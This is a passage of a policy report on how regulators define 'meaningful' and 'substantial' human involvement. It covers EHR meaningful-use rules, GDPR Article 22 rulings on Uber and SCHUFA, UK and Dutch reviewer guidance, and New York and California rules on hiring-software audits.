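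Those figures come from *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals*, which criticises the programme for requiring processes, such as collecting data and counting messages, that were disconnected from clinical practice, without requiring outcomes. Some people called the programme "check the box". The study also cites research finding that the policy failed to lead to more advanced uses, including exchanging records between providers. *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* reports that hospitals adopted some functions earlier than others, and contrasts those the programme required with more advanced ones. That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because CMS deliberately started with basic functions that hospitals would probably have bought first anyway.

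Doctors complained mostly about time. Before Stage 1 began, many told CMS that they would have to count paper prescriptions and laboratory results by hand to work out their percentages, and several warned of "alert fatigue", in which staff see so many warnings that they stop reading them. In a 2014 survey, members of the American College of Physicians estimated that electronic records added about 48 minutes of work a day. They would have spent some of that time on the software whatever the thresholds were, so the survey does not show how much of the burden came from meaningful use.

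### Sixteen drug codes

Doctors could earn the payments only with certified software. To get its software certified, a company had to declare that the software met federal criteria and pass a test by an accredited outside body. CMS had linked each objective to a certification criterion so that a doctor who bought a certified product would not miss an objective because of the technology.

In May 2017 eClinicalWorks, one of the largest sellers of these systems, and several of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle a government lawsuit. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, certified software had to be able to retrieve any drug code from a complete standard database. The government alleged that the company had instead typed the 16 codes needed for the test directly into its program, so the software passed without having this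 function. The government also alleged that the software sometimes failed to check for drug interactions, did not record users' actions accurately, and made it hard for doctors to move patient data to a competitor's system.

Because doctors had claimed payments for using certified software, the government argued that the company had caused them to submit false claims. The case settled without a court finding anyone liable, and the settlement also covered allegations that the company had paid kickbacks to customers who promoted the product. The company and three founders were responsible for nearly all of the $155 million, while a developer owed $50,000 and two project managers owed $15,000 each.

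The certification body did not uncover the problem. Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City, sued as a whistleblower in 2015 and received about $30 million of the settlement. Delaney's lawyer told Healthcare Dive that this was the first time the government had held an electronic records vendor accountable for failing federal standards.

This kind of shortcut is easy when the test questions are known in advance. If the tester had drawn 16 codes at random from the full database, even software that held half of all the codes would have passed only about once in 65,000 attempts. The settlement relied on continuing supervision instead. For five years an outside organisation had to assess the company's quality control and report on it twice a year, and the company had to give customers free updates and let them move their data elsewhere without penalty. The certification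 programme required products to be tested in real use, but *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* reports that these later evaluations "were never effective".

### A new name and a points system

In 2018 CMS renamed the programme "Promoting Interoperability", after the ability of different systems to exchange and use each other's records. By then most doctors had moved to a broader Medicare payment scheme that included electronic records as one component. For hospitals, CMS also replaced the all-or-nothing test with a score, and from 2019 a hospital needed 50 points out of 100. The phrase "meaningful use" disappeared from everyday rules, although it remains in the statute.

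Because the programme used percentages rather than a general duty, a doctor could work out before buying a system whether she was likely to qualify, and CMS could pay thousands of hospitals without asking a judge what "meaningful" meant. The agency also had to publish each change with its reasons. The date on which the threshold fell from 5% of patients to one patient is therefore on record, but there is no such date for when judges in discrimination cases stopped asking whether grievance procedures worked. Organised providers strongly influenced the numbers, but they had to do so largely in public.

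The drawback of percentages was that CMS could set them only for things that software could count. A hospital earned nothing extra for exceeding a threshold, and under the original test a doctor who met 14 of the 15 compulsory objectives could receive nothing. With a general standard, inspectors could have asked whether warnings had ever changed a prescription, much as the PCAOB's inspectors came to ask what a manager had done before signing. But they would have had to ask this at more than 4,000 hospitals and far more practices, and providers would have disputed the answers. Regulators who apply the word "meaningful" to human involvement in automated decisions have not set percentages for it.

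A numerical test can also measure something closer to the result. The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that rates hospital safety, has hospitals enter dangerous orders for invented patients into the systems they actually use, and scores them on how many orders trigger a warning. This resembles adding deliberately wrong refusals to a loan officer's queue, except that it tests whether the software gives a warning, not whether the doctor heeds it.

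## "Meaningful" human involvement in automated decisions

European data protection authorities use the word "meaningful" to describe human involvement in a decision that software prepares. If a loan officer is meaningfully involved in refusing a loan, the main European restrictions on automated decisions do not cover the refusal. A lender that wants to avoid those restrictions therefore has a reason to count a quick click as meaningful involvement.

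### From "solely" to "meaningful"

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the rule to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour solely by automated processing. The European Union turned the idea into a general right in Article 15 of its 1995 data protection directive. In 1992, while legislators were still debating the directive, the European Commission warned that an official may give a computer's result too much weight, because it looks objective, and stop exercising judgment. Article 15 did little about this because it covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Read literally, that excluded decisions by officials who relied too heavily on a computer.

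The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in May 2018, kept the word "solely". Its Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or "similarly significant" effect on a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Human involvement before the decision therefore keeps the article from applying. An organisation may make decisions covered by the article only if it needs them for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene afterwards, state their own view and contest the result.

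Article 22 does not specify how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. The EU's data protection authorities addressed this in joint guidelines, adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and its oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply computer-generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The authorities also read Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody complains.

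Britain's regulator likewise advised that reviewers should check a system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). But guidelines do not bind courts, and several years passed before a court applied this test to a company whose employees actually reviewed cases.

### Uber's risk team

Drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters, after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber answered that its software only flagged suspicious activity. Specialists in a risk team then investigated, and two of them had to agree before the company closed an account. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in March 2021 and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

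The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding on April 4, 2023. It expected Uber to show that its employees had actually influenced the outcome. Uber had not adequately explained what their review consisted of or what qualified them to do it, and the court concluded that their part was little more than a symbolic act. The drivers therefore had a right to an explanation. In a parallel case, Ola, another ride-hailing company, used software that calculated a fraud probability score and an earnings profile for each driver and used them in offering rides. The court treated this as automated decision-making too, and ordered Ola to give the drivers information about it.

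Article 22 did not change between the two Uber judgments, and both courts considered the same procedure, in which two employees had to agree. That review was enough in 2021 and insufficient in 2023, so the standard had clearly tightened. Uber's investigators may have been careful, as the 2023 court held only that Uber had failed to prove it. A company that reads the judgment might respond by hiring better reviewers or, at lower cost, by keeping better files on the ones it has.

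### SCHUFA's credit scores

SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, sells lenders a score that predicts whether a person will repay. A loan applicant rejected by a lender asked SCHUFA to disclose the data behind the score and erase incorrect entries. SCHUFA revealed the score and an outline of its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. If so, the applicant could not learn the reasons from anyone, because the lender did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA had no duty to explain a decision it had not made.

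The administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled on December 7, 2023 that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, and the agency must comply with Article 22. The judges gave "decision" a broad meaning, partly because companies could otherwise get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse the loan in almost every case. It still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

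Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reached nearly the opposite result in 2014, under the older law. It held that a score was not an automated decision if it only served as a basis for a person's final decision. Since the 2023 ruling, judges can no longer rely only on the presence of a bank clerk and must also ask what determined the outcome.

Other authorities have followed. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that Austria's data protection authority ruled in September 2025 that automated credit-scoring indicators were unlawful under Article 22. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores, and in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

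"Draws strongly" is itself vague. A lender that refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score clearly meets the standard, but it is much less clear whether a lender that refuses 60 does. An agency could sell the same score to both, and its duties would then depend on how each lender used it, which the agency may be unable to see.

### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

The GDPR uses "meaningful" to describe the explanation people receive about automated decisions, not the quality of any human review. Articles 13 to 15 require organisations that make such decisions to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved".

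The leading case on this phrase began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had automatically assessed the customer as a poor risk. On February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had applied to the customer's data. A complicated formula would not be enough, since few people could understand it, but it could help to explain how different data would have changed the result. An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the ruling on May 28, 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

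The two uses of "meaningful" are connected in practice because the right to an explanation is firmest for decisions that fall under Article 22. A company that can show meaningful human involvement may therefore also avoid having to explain its software. This is largely why Uber's drivers disputed the risk team's role.

### What the Dutch authority expects of a reviewer

By 2025 organisations knew that a symbolic review was not enough, but had little advice on what would be. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, published a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), for comment in March and a final version in July. It had already encountered the problem in government, at the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax office, which uses software to select tax returns and benefit claims. In response to the authority's advice, the tax office listed three serious concerns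 that the authority had raised. One was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the office could not yet demonstrate that it did.

The draft covers the reviewer, the technology, the process and the organisation's governance. The most demanding part concerns the information a reviewer may use. An algorithm might flag a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, but a reviewer would quickly notice that the worker had a dentist's appointment. An empty address field might look suspicious until someone realises that the person's address is protected. If reviewers cannot consider such facts, the decision may still count as solely automated.

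Several of the draft's other points are about the reviewer's screen. A risk score shown in red suggests guilt before the reviewer has read anything, and a reviewer can learn almost nothing from a bare figure such as 0.5. The draft also gives binary choices as an example of software limiting a person's options, and the invented bank's officers had such a choice, since they could select only "uphold" or "override".

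The authority declined to set a minimum review time because the right amount depends on the context. It would instead look at how many cases a reviewer handles each day and whether managers set targets. Reviewers must also overrule the system when necessary, not merely have the formal power to do so. In Polish employment offices, for example, staff could correct an algorithm's profile of a jobseeker but rarely did. The handbook stated that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned staff that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves.

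The authority also suggested ways to test a review. An organisation can count how often reviewers reject the algorithm's output, as a starting point for further investigation. It can have reviewers decide some cases before they see the output, or plant misleading results and check whether anybody notices, which the authority compares to mystery shopping. Besides costing money, these tests may make reviewers who know they are being watched more reluctant to disagree with the software.

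The authority insists that its document is not a checklist. Organisations had asked for practical help, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), and the draft consists largely of questions for them to answer. A compliance department could easily turn these into a form and file the answers, as the invented bank did with its codes. But some questions, such as how often reviewers overrule the algorithm, require evidence that a form alone cannot supply. The final version also includes override rates among its measures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

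The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a paper on human oversight of automated decisions in September 2025. It too warned that adding a person does not by itself make a system safe, and that the person needs the means to understand the system and intervene. Ben Green and Ben Wagner, who study human oversight, had gone further at a privacy-engineering event in 2024. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, they warned that organisations can blame reviewers for harm caused by bad design or by the choice to use the system at all.

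### A fine for having no reviewer

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, through a human rights organisation. It moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. Between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the company has since stopped doing this and has appealed.

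CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud and removed them for low ratings. The 2023 judgment, by contrast, concerned drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud after its risk team had looked at them. On the Dutch regulator's findings, the fine therefore required no view on what "meaningful" means. In Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, an Uber spokesperson strongly disagrees with the decision and says that the company's policies include human reviews.

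The fine's deterrent effect on other companies is uncertain. It came to about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, or 46% of the legal maximum, and was nearly three times the authority's previous fine against the company. But PPC Land cites figures showing that the Dutch authority imposed fines in only 0.03% of its cases from 2018 to 2023. Companies have overturned or are contesting close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines that European authorities have announced under the GDPR. In Calfee and Craswell's terms, the penalty is heavy but the chance of paying it is small. The chance is smaller still for a company that employs token reviewers, because a regulator needs much more evidence to show that a review was empty than that none took place.

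### Britain puts the phrase into statute

After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR, including Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on February 5, 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This wording comes from the 2018 guidelines, which no longer bound the UK when the act made it law. The act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone judging it to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. It also lets the government specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement.

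The same act relaxed the rules that depend on the definition. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox calls this a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, with a legal or similarly significant effect | The same, with "solely" defined as no meaningful human involvement |
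| When an organisation may make them | Only for a contract, under a law, or with explicit consent | Generally allowed, with restrictions on sensitive data such as health |
| What the person can require | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, a way to contest the decision | The same, plus information about the decision |
| Who can settle what counts as human involvement | Courts, and ultimately the EU's Court of Justice | Courts, and ministers by regulation |

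On March 31, 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out five criteria for the reviewer. The reviewer should assess the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome, have the ability to influence it, and have the discretion and authority to alter it. The reviewer also needs training in the system's logic and limits, and must take account of the data behind the decision. Reviewers should apply the criteria "every time they make a decision about a person", and the organisation should keep a record of how they were involved. Neither designing the system beforehand nor typing in the data counts as involvement.

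The ICO's example of a sufficient review requires less of the reviewer than the Dutch one. An automated clocking-in system reports that an employee has been late a certain number of times, and a manager issues a warning after reviewing "that data". Nothing in the example suggests that the manager asked the employee for a reason, whereas the Dutch reviewer is supposed to find out about reasons such as a dentist appointment.

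The draft may also exempt some systems from the rules. In the ICO's view, a system makes no decision if it only applies a rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. An employer could argue that the same is true of software that rejects every applicant without a particular qualification. If accepted, that argument would narrow the scope of the duty without changing the meaning of "meaningful". The draft widens the scope in other respects. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* points to new examples of significant effects, including discriminatory offers and recommendations that nudge teenagers toward unhealthy eating.

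The consultation closed on May 29, and the regulator's functions passed to a new body, the Information Commission, on September 30. In mid-November, the Information Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the new guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The older guidance remains available until the regulator finishes the new version, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), and the new version will feed into a statutory code of practice. The details of the five criteria could therefore still change.

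The EU may relax its rules as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 into a list of conditions under which organisations may make decisions automatically, even where a human could have made them. According to PPC Land, that wording would have changed the authority's analysis of Uber.

### Systems labelled "decision support"

On the day it published its draft guidance, the ICO reported on its discussions with more than 30 employers about automated recruitment, held from March 2025 to January 2026. Many had described their tools as decision support. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the regulator concluded that often nobody was meaningfully involved and the tools themselves were making decisions with significant effects on candidates. These candidates lacked safeguards they may have been entitled to, such as a way to contest a rejection. The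 employers took part voluntarily, so the findings do not show how common the problem is, though companies with something to hide had reason to stay away.

The accompanying impact assessment, the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), estimates how many organisations the rules affect. In a 2024 government survey, only 1% of British businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making, and 10% of large ones did. The ICO notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", and infers that true prevalence is low because many systems keep some human involvement. However, the recruitment report found that employers used such labels when there was often no meaningful involvement. If the same is true outside recruitment, the 1% mostly counts organisations that admit the rules apply to them.

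The impact assessment also cites a survey of businesses that use AI, in which 84% said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. These figures cover every use of AI, including drafting emails, and respondents decided for themselves what "significant" meant. An employer in the recruitment report could honestly have placed itself in the 67%. In financial services, 55% of AI applications involved some automated decision-making in 2024, but only 2% of those were fully autonomous. Nearly all the rest had some human involvement, but the figures don't show whether it was meaningful.

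Britain's looser consequences for automated decisions might reduce the mislabelling of them as decision support. Suppose an employer receives 5,000 applications and pays its reviewers £30 an hour. A careful ten-minute review of each application costs £25,000, while a nominal one-minute review costs £2,500. Openly automated rejection, with a half-hour review for the 5% of applicants who ask for it, costs £3,750. Under the old Article 22, this last option was unlawful unless an exception applied, so the cheap choice was to automate the decisions, add a nominal review and call the system decision support. Now open automation costs only £1,250 more than the nominal review and removes the legal risk. However, 4,750 applicants still get no human review under it, and the employer has even less reason to pay for a careful review of every application.

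### Three doubtful reviewers

Suppose an officer at the invented bank approves 99% of the system's 6,000 automated refusals a month and overrides the other 60. If 60 of the refusals were wrong, the officer may have caught every mistake. If 600 were wrong, the officer missed at least 540. The approval rate is the same in both cases, which is why the Dutch authority treats it only as a reason to investigate further.

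Planting wrong refusals among an officer's cases can help distinguish an attentive officer from one who overrides at random. An officer who overrides one case in 100 at random would catch three or more of 50 planted refusals in only about one test in 70, while an attentive officer should catch most of them. Without such a test, a bank would probably struggle to show a Dutch court that the officer had any real influence. If the score comes from an outside agency, the near-perfect match between score and outcome also suggests that the bank "draws strongly" on the score, even if they match because the score is accurate.

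The case for meaningful involvement is much weaker if the officer sees only the score. Under the 2018 guidelines, a reviewer should consider all the relevant data, and the ICO's fifth criterion is similar. Permission to overrule the score does not help much, because the officer has no other information on which to base a disagreement. In the EU, the agency that produced the score may then fall under Article 22 as well. British courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, which came after Brexit, so a British agency may be able to argue that only the lender decides. The answer would change if the officer could open the file and call the applicant, and did so often enough to affect some of the results.

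Sampling is the hardest case because it may be the better use of the officers' time. The bank's two officers have 2.8 minutes for each of the 6,000 refusals. If they examined only 300, they would have 56 minutes for each, enough to check the payslip, call the applicant and notice that refusals in one district had doubled. But the ICO considers ad hoc spot-checking insufficient, because the unchecked decisions get no human involvement. On that view the other 5,700 refusals are solely automated, whatever the officers learn from the sample. A bank in the EU would then need a contract, a law or explicit consent to justify them. A British bank could openly automate them if it informed applicants and gave them a way to object and ask for a person. That remedy depends on people knowing about it, and a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026 found that almost 40% of people in the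 Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for a person to step in.

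## "Substantially" replacing human judgment: rules in New York and California

European regulators decide whether the rules on automated decisions apply by asking whether human involvement is "meaningful". New York City and California draw a similar boundary with the word "substantially". In New York, employers must commission bias audits of hiring software that substantially assists or replaces a person's judgment. California gives people rights when technology substantially replaces a human decision. Officials in both places had to define the word, and both narrowed the range of uses covered before the rules took effect.

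### Which uses New York's rule leaves out

New York's city council enacted Local Law 144 in 2021. The law, quoted in Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*, covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation, but only when an employer uses that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. The original proposal was meant to include most automated employment tools, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. But "assist" is still a broad word, since a recruiter who glances at a score before reading a résumé has had some assistance.

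The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had to define how much assistance is substantial. Under its first draft, from September 2022, assistance was substantial if an employer relied on the output alone, gave it more weight than any other criterion, or used it to "overrule or modify" a conclusion reached by a person or derived from another factor (National Law Review, *NYC Issues Proposed Rules for Its Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*). The second draft, DCWP (2022), dropped "or modify". The final version, DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), kept the shorter wording and took effect that July.

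The rule applies if an employer gives the software's score 40% of a candidate's total mark, and an interview and a written test 30% each. It no longer applies if the employer cuts the score's weight to 30% and raises the other two to 35% each, although the score may still decide who gets the job when the other marks are close. Or suppose a recruiter lowers a candidate's rating from eight out of ten to six after seeing a poor score from the software. The first draft would have covered this, but the final rule would cover it only if the score overturned the recruiter's conclusion.

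The department did widen its technical description of the software between the second draft and the final rule. It also made clear that an employer needs an audit even if the software only selects résumés for interview and a person makes the final choice. But an employer can change the weight it gives a score without changing the software, so two employers with the same product can have different duties.

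Recruiters with many applications to process may also give a score far more weight than their employer's policy does. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, told the department that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year, or about 29 per post, and needed data analytics to process them, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022).

### California's three conditions

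The California Privacy Protection Agency's 2024 draft rules on automated decisions also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision. Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency to be careful not to stifle the industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. In May 2025 the agency simplified the definition after broad criticism (Faegre Drinker, 2025). To be covered by the final rules, technology must replace or substantially replace human decision-making. The law firm Freshfields notes that facilitating a decision is not enough.

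The rules give "substantially replace" an unusual meaning. In ordinary speech, software that settles 95 cases out of 100 has substantially replaced the clerk who settles the other five. In California, a business substantially replaces human decision-making only if it uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

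Applied literally, these conditions are demanding. A reviewer who sees only a score probably fails to meet them, because there is nothing else to analyse. The invented bank's officers check a payslip, but they need a supervisor's approval to override a refusal, so their authority is doubtful. But the conditions set no minimum time for a review, and a business can document a reviewer's training and authority much more easily than it can show that the reviewer analysed anything.

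If the technology falls under the rules, people can opt out of it in certain contexts and ask how a business used it to make decisions about them. National Law Review advises organisations that they can avoid these "burdensome" duties if there is sufficient human involvement. An employer could follow that advice by giving its reviewers more time and information, or by describing its existing review more generously, as British employers did when they called their systems "decision support".

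New York's rule depends mainly on the weight given to the score, while California's depends on the person who reviews it. The table applies both rules to four ways of using a candidate's score, and assumes that the recruiters in the second and third rows meet California's three conditions.

| Use of the score | New York, first draft | New York, final rule | California, final rules |
|---|---|---|---|
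| Software rejects everyone below a cut-off, and nobody looks | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Score counts for 40% and two other criteria for 30% each; a recruiter reviews the file and can decide otherwise | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Recruiter lowers a rating after seeing a poor score, but keeps the same conclusion | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Score counts for 30% and two other criteria for 35% each; software adds up the marks, and nobody reviews the result | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered |

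The second row shows that employers can leave the scope of California's rules much more easily than New York's. A New York employer has to reduce the weight of the score, while a California employer can keep the weight and add a qualified reviewer. Colorado's replacement law uses the phrase "materially influence" and leaves a similar question to the attorney general's rules.

### How a bias audit works

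A New York employer whose software is covered must commission an independent bias audit every year and post a summary on its website. It must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the software. The audit compares groups by selection rate, which is the number selected divided by the number who applied. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate.

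In an example from DCWP, the software selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.98 for women. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and then for combinations with sex. In the same example, the software selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), which gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84.

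US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method harms a group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits* that this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Fred Oswald of Rice University commented on the city's first draft that the rule gives odd results at the extremes. Selection rates of 1.5% and 2%, half a percentage point apart, fail it, while rates of 76% and 95%, 19 points apart, pass.

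In a small group, a single selection can change the ratio considerably. The city's example includes 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom the software selects seven, for a ratio of 0.79. With one more selection, the ratio would be 0.90. The final rule therefore lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which here means fewer than 52 people, as long as the summary explains the omission and gives the group's size and selection rate.

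Some software scores every candidate but selects none. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all candidates. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women scored above it, the ratio of the two shares is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 16 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a quarter of a man's.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In the city's second example, software that scores candidates for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer that published this result would have met its duty under the law and could keep using the software, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

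Liz O'Sullivan of Parity, a company that sold such audits, warned the city in 2022 that its narrow calculation could affect the whole trade. Parity had already carried out audits that went much deeper than the draft required, and she expected clients to lose interest in them. Parity had a commercial interest in thorough audits, but her concern has some support. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that another audit firm, Eticas.ai, has since built to fit its broader auditing method to the law's specific requirements.

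O'Sullivan also described how a pooled figure can hide discrimination. In an invented example, 100 men and 400 women apply for nursing jobs, and the software selects half of each group. For engineering jobs, it selects 200 of 400 men but only 20 of 100 women. Overall, it selects 50% of the men and 44% of the women, a ratio of 0.88. For engineering alone, the ratio is 0.40.

Missing data can have the same effect. Suppose an employer knows the sex of 800 applicants, and the software selects 200 of the 400 men and 180 of the 400 women, for a ratio of 0.90. Another 400 applicants did not state their sex. If half are women, and the software selected 100 of the men in this group but only 50 of the women, the true ratio is 0.77. Gerchick and colleagues studied 116 audits in 44 reports and found that the ratio could often fall below 0.8 once they allowed for missing data. The city requires the summary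 to include the number of people left out of the calculation, but readers can't tell from that number whether the true ratio is higher or lower.

### Few audits to be found

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports on a search by 155 Cornell University students in autumn 2023. The students looked for audits from 391 employers as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, though nearly all of these use software to handle applications.

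The lack of a posted audit doesn't prove that an employer ignored the law. The employer may use no such software, or may have decided that its software is out of scope. It may not have heard of the law, or may be waiting for an auditor. It may have notified candidates by email, or put the documents where the students missed them. It may have paid for an audit and chosen not to publish it. Only some of these possibilities would break the law, and an outsider can't tell which applies. Among the 267 employers with New York jobs, the number that unlawfully failed to post an audit could be anywhere from 0 to 253.

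Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" and attribute it to employers' discretion over whether the law covers them. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its software was not the kind the law covers. Others announced that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but the rule also covers a score that outweighs every other criterion. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

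The published results look almost too good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of software covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. The researchers also know of one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may simply have stopped using the software.

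An employer with a bad result has a reason to keep it private. The city's penalty is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant win a lawsuit for much more. Similarly, companies that reported weak accounting controls were sued more often than companies that did not report them.

### The city's count and the state's

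In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The DCWP had examined 32 companies that had posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting.

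The department had relied mainly on complaints, which rarely came. To find out why, the Comptroller's staff called the city's information line, and 75% of their test calls about hiring software never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Routing every call correctly would only partly solve the problem, because rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them and are even less likely to know how heavily the score counted.

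The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to monitor the yearly audits and ask employers to demonstrate their software. But it declined to look for violators without a complaint, to study why complaints were so few, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The department can therefore inspect posted audits more strictly and still learn nothing about employers that post none.

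That could change under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department generally, and reports that its funding and staff have grown. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

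### Independent auditors in Gujarat

New York tightened its definition of an "independent" auditor while narrowing the law's scope. A commenter on the first draft, Mike Fetzer, noticed that a software vendor could audit its own product if the employees doing the audit had not worked on it. The final rule excludes anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the software, and anyone who works for the employer or vendor or has a financial interest in either. But the employer still hires the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again the next year has a reason to please the employer.

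A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when an outsider chooses and pays the auditor. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and send the results to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

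The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in a new system for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The other factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

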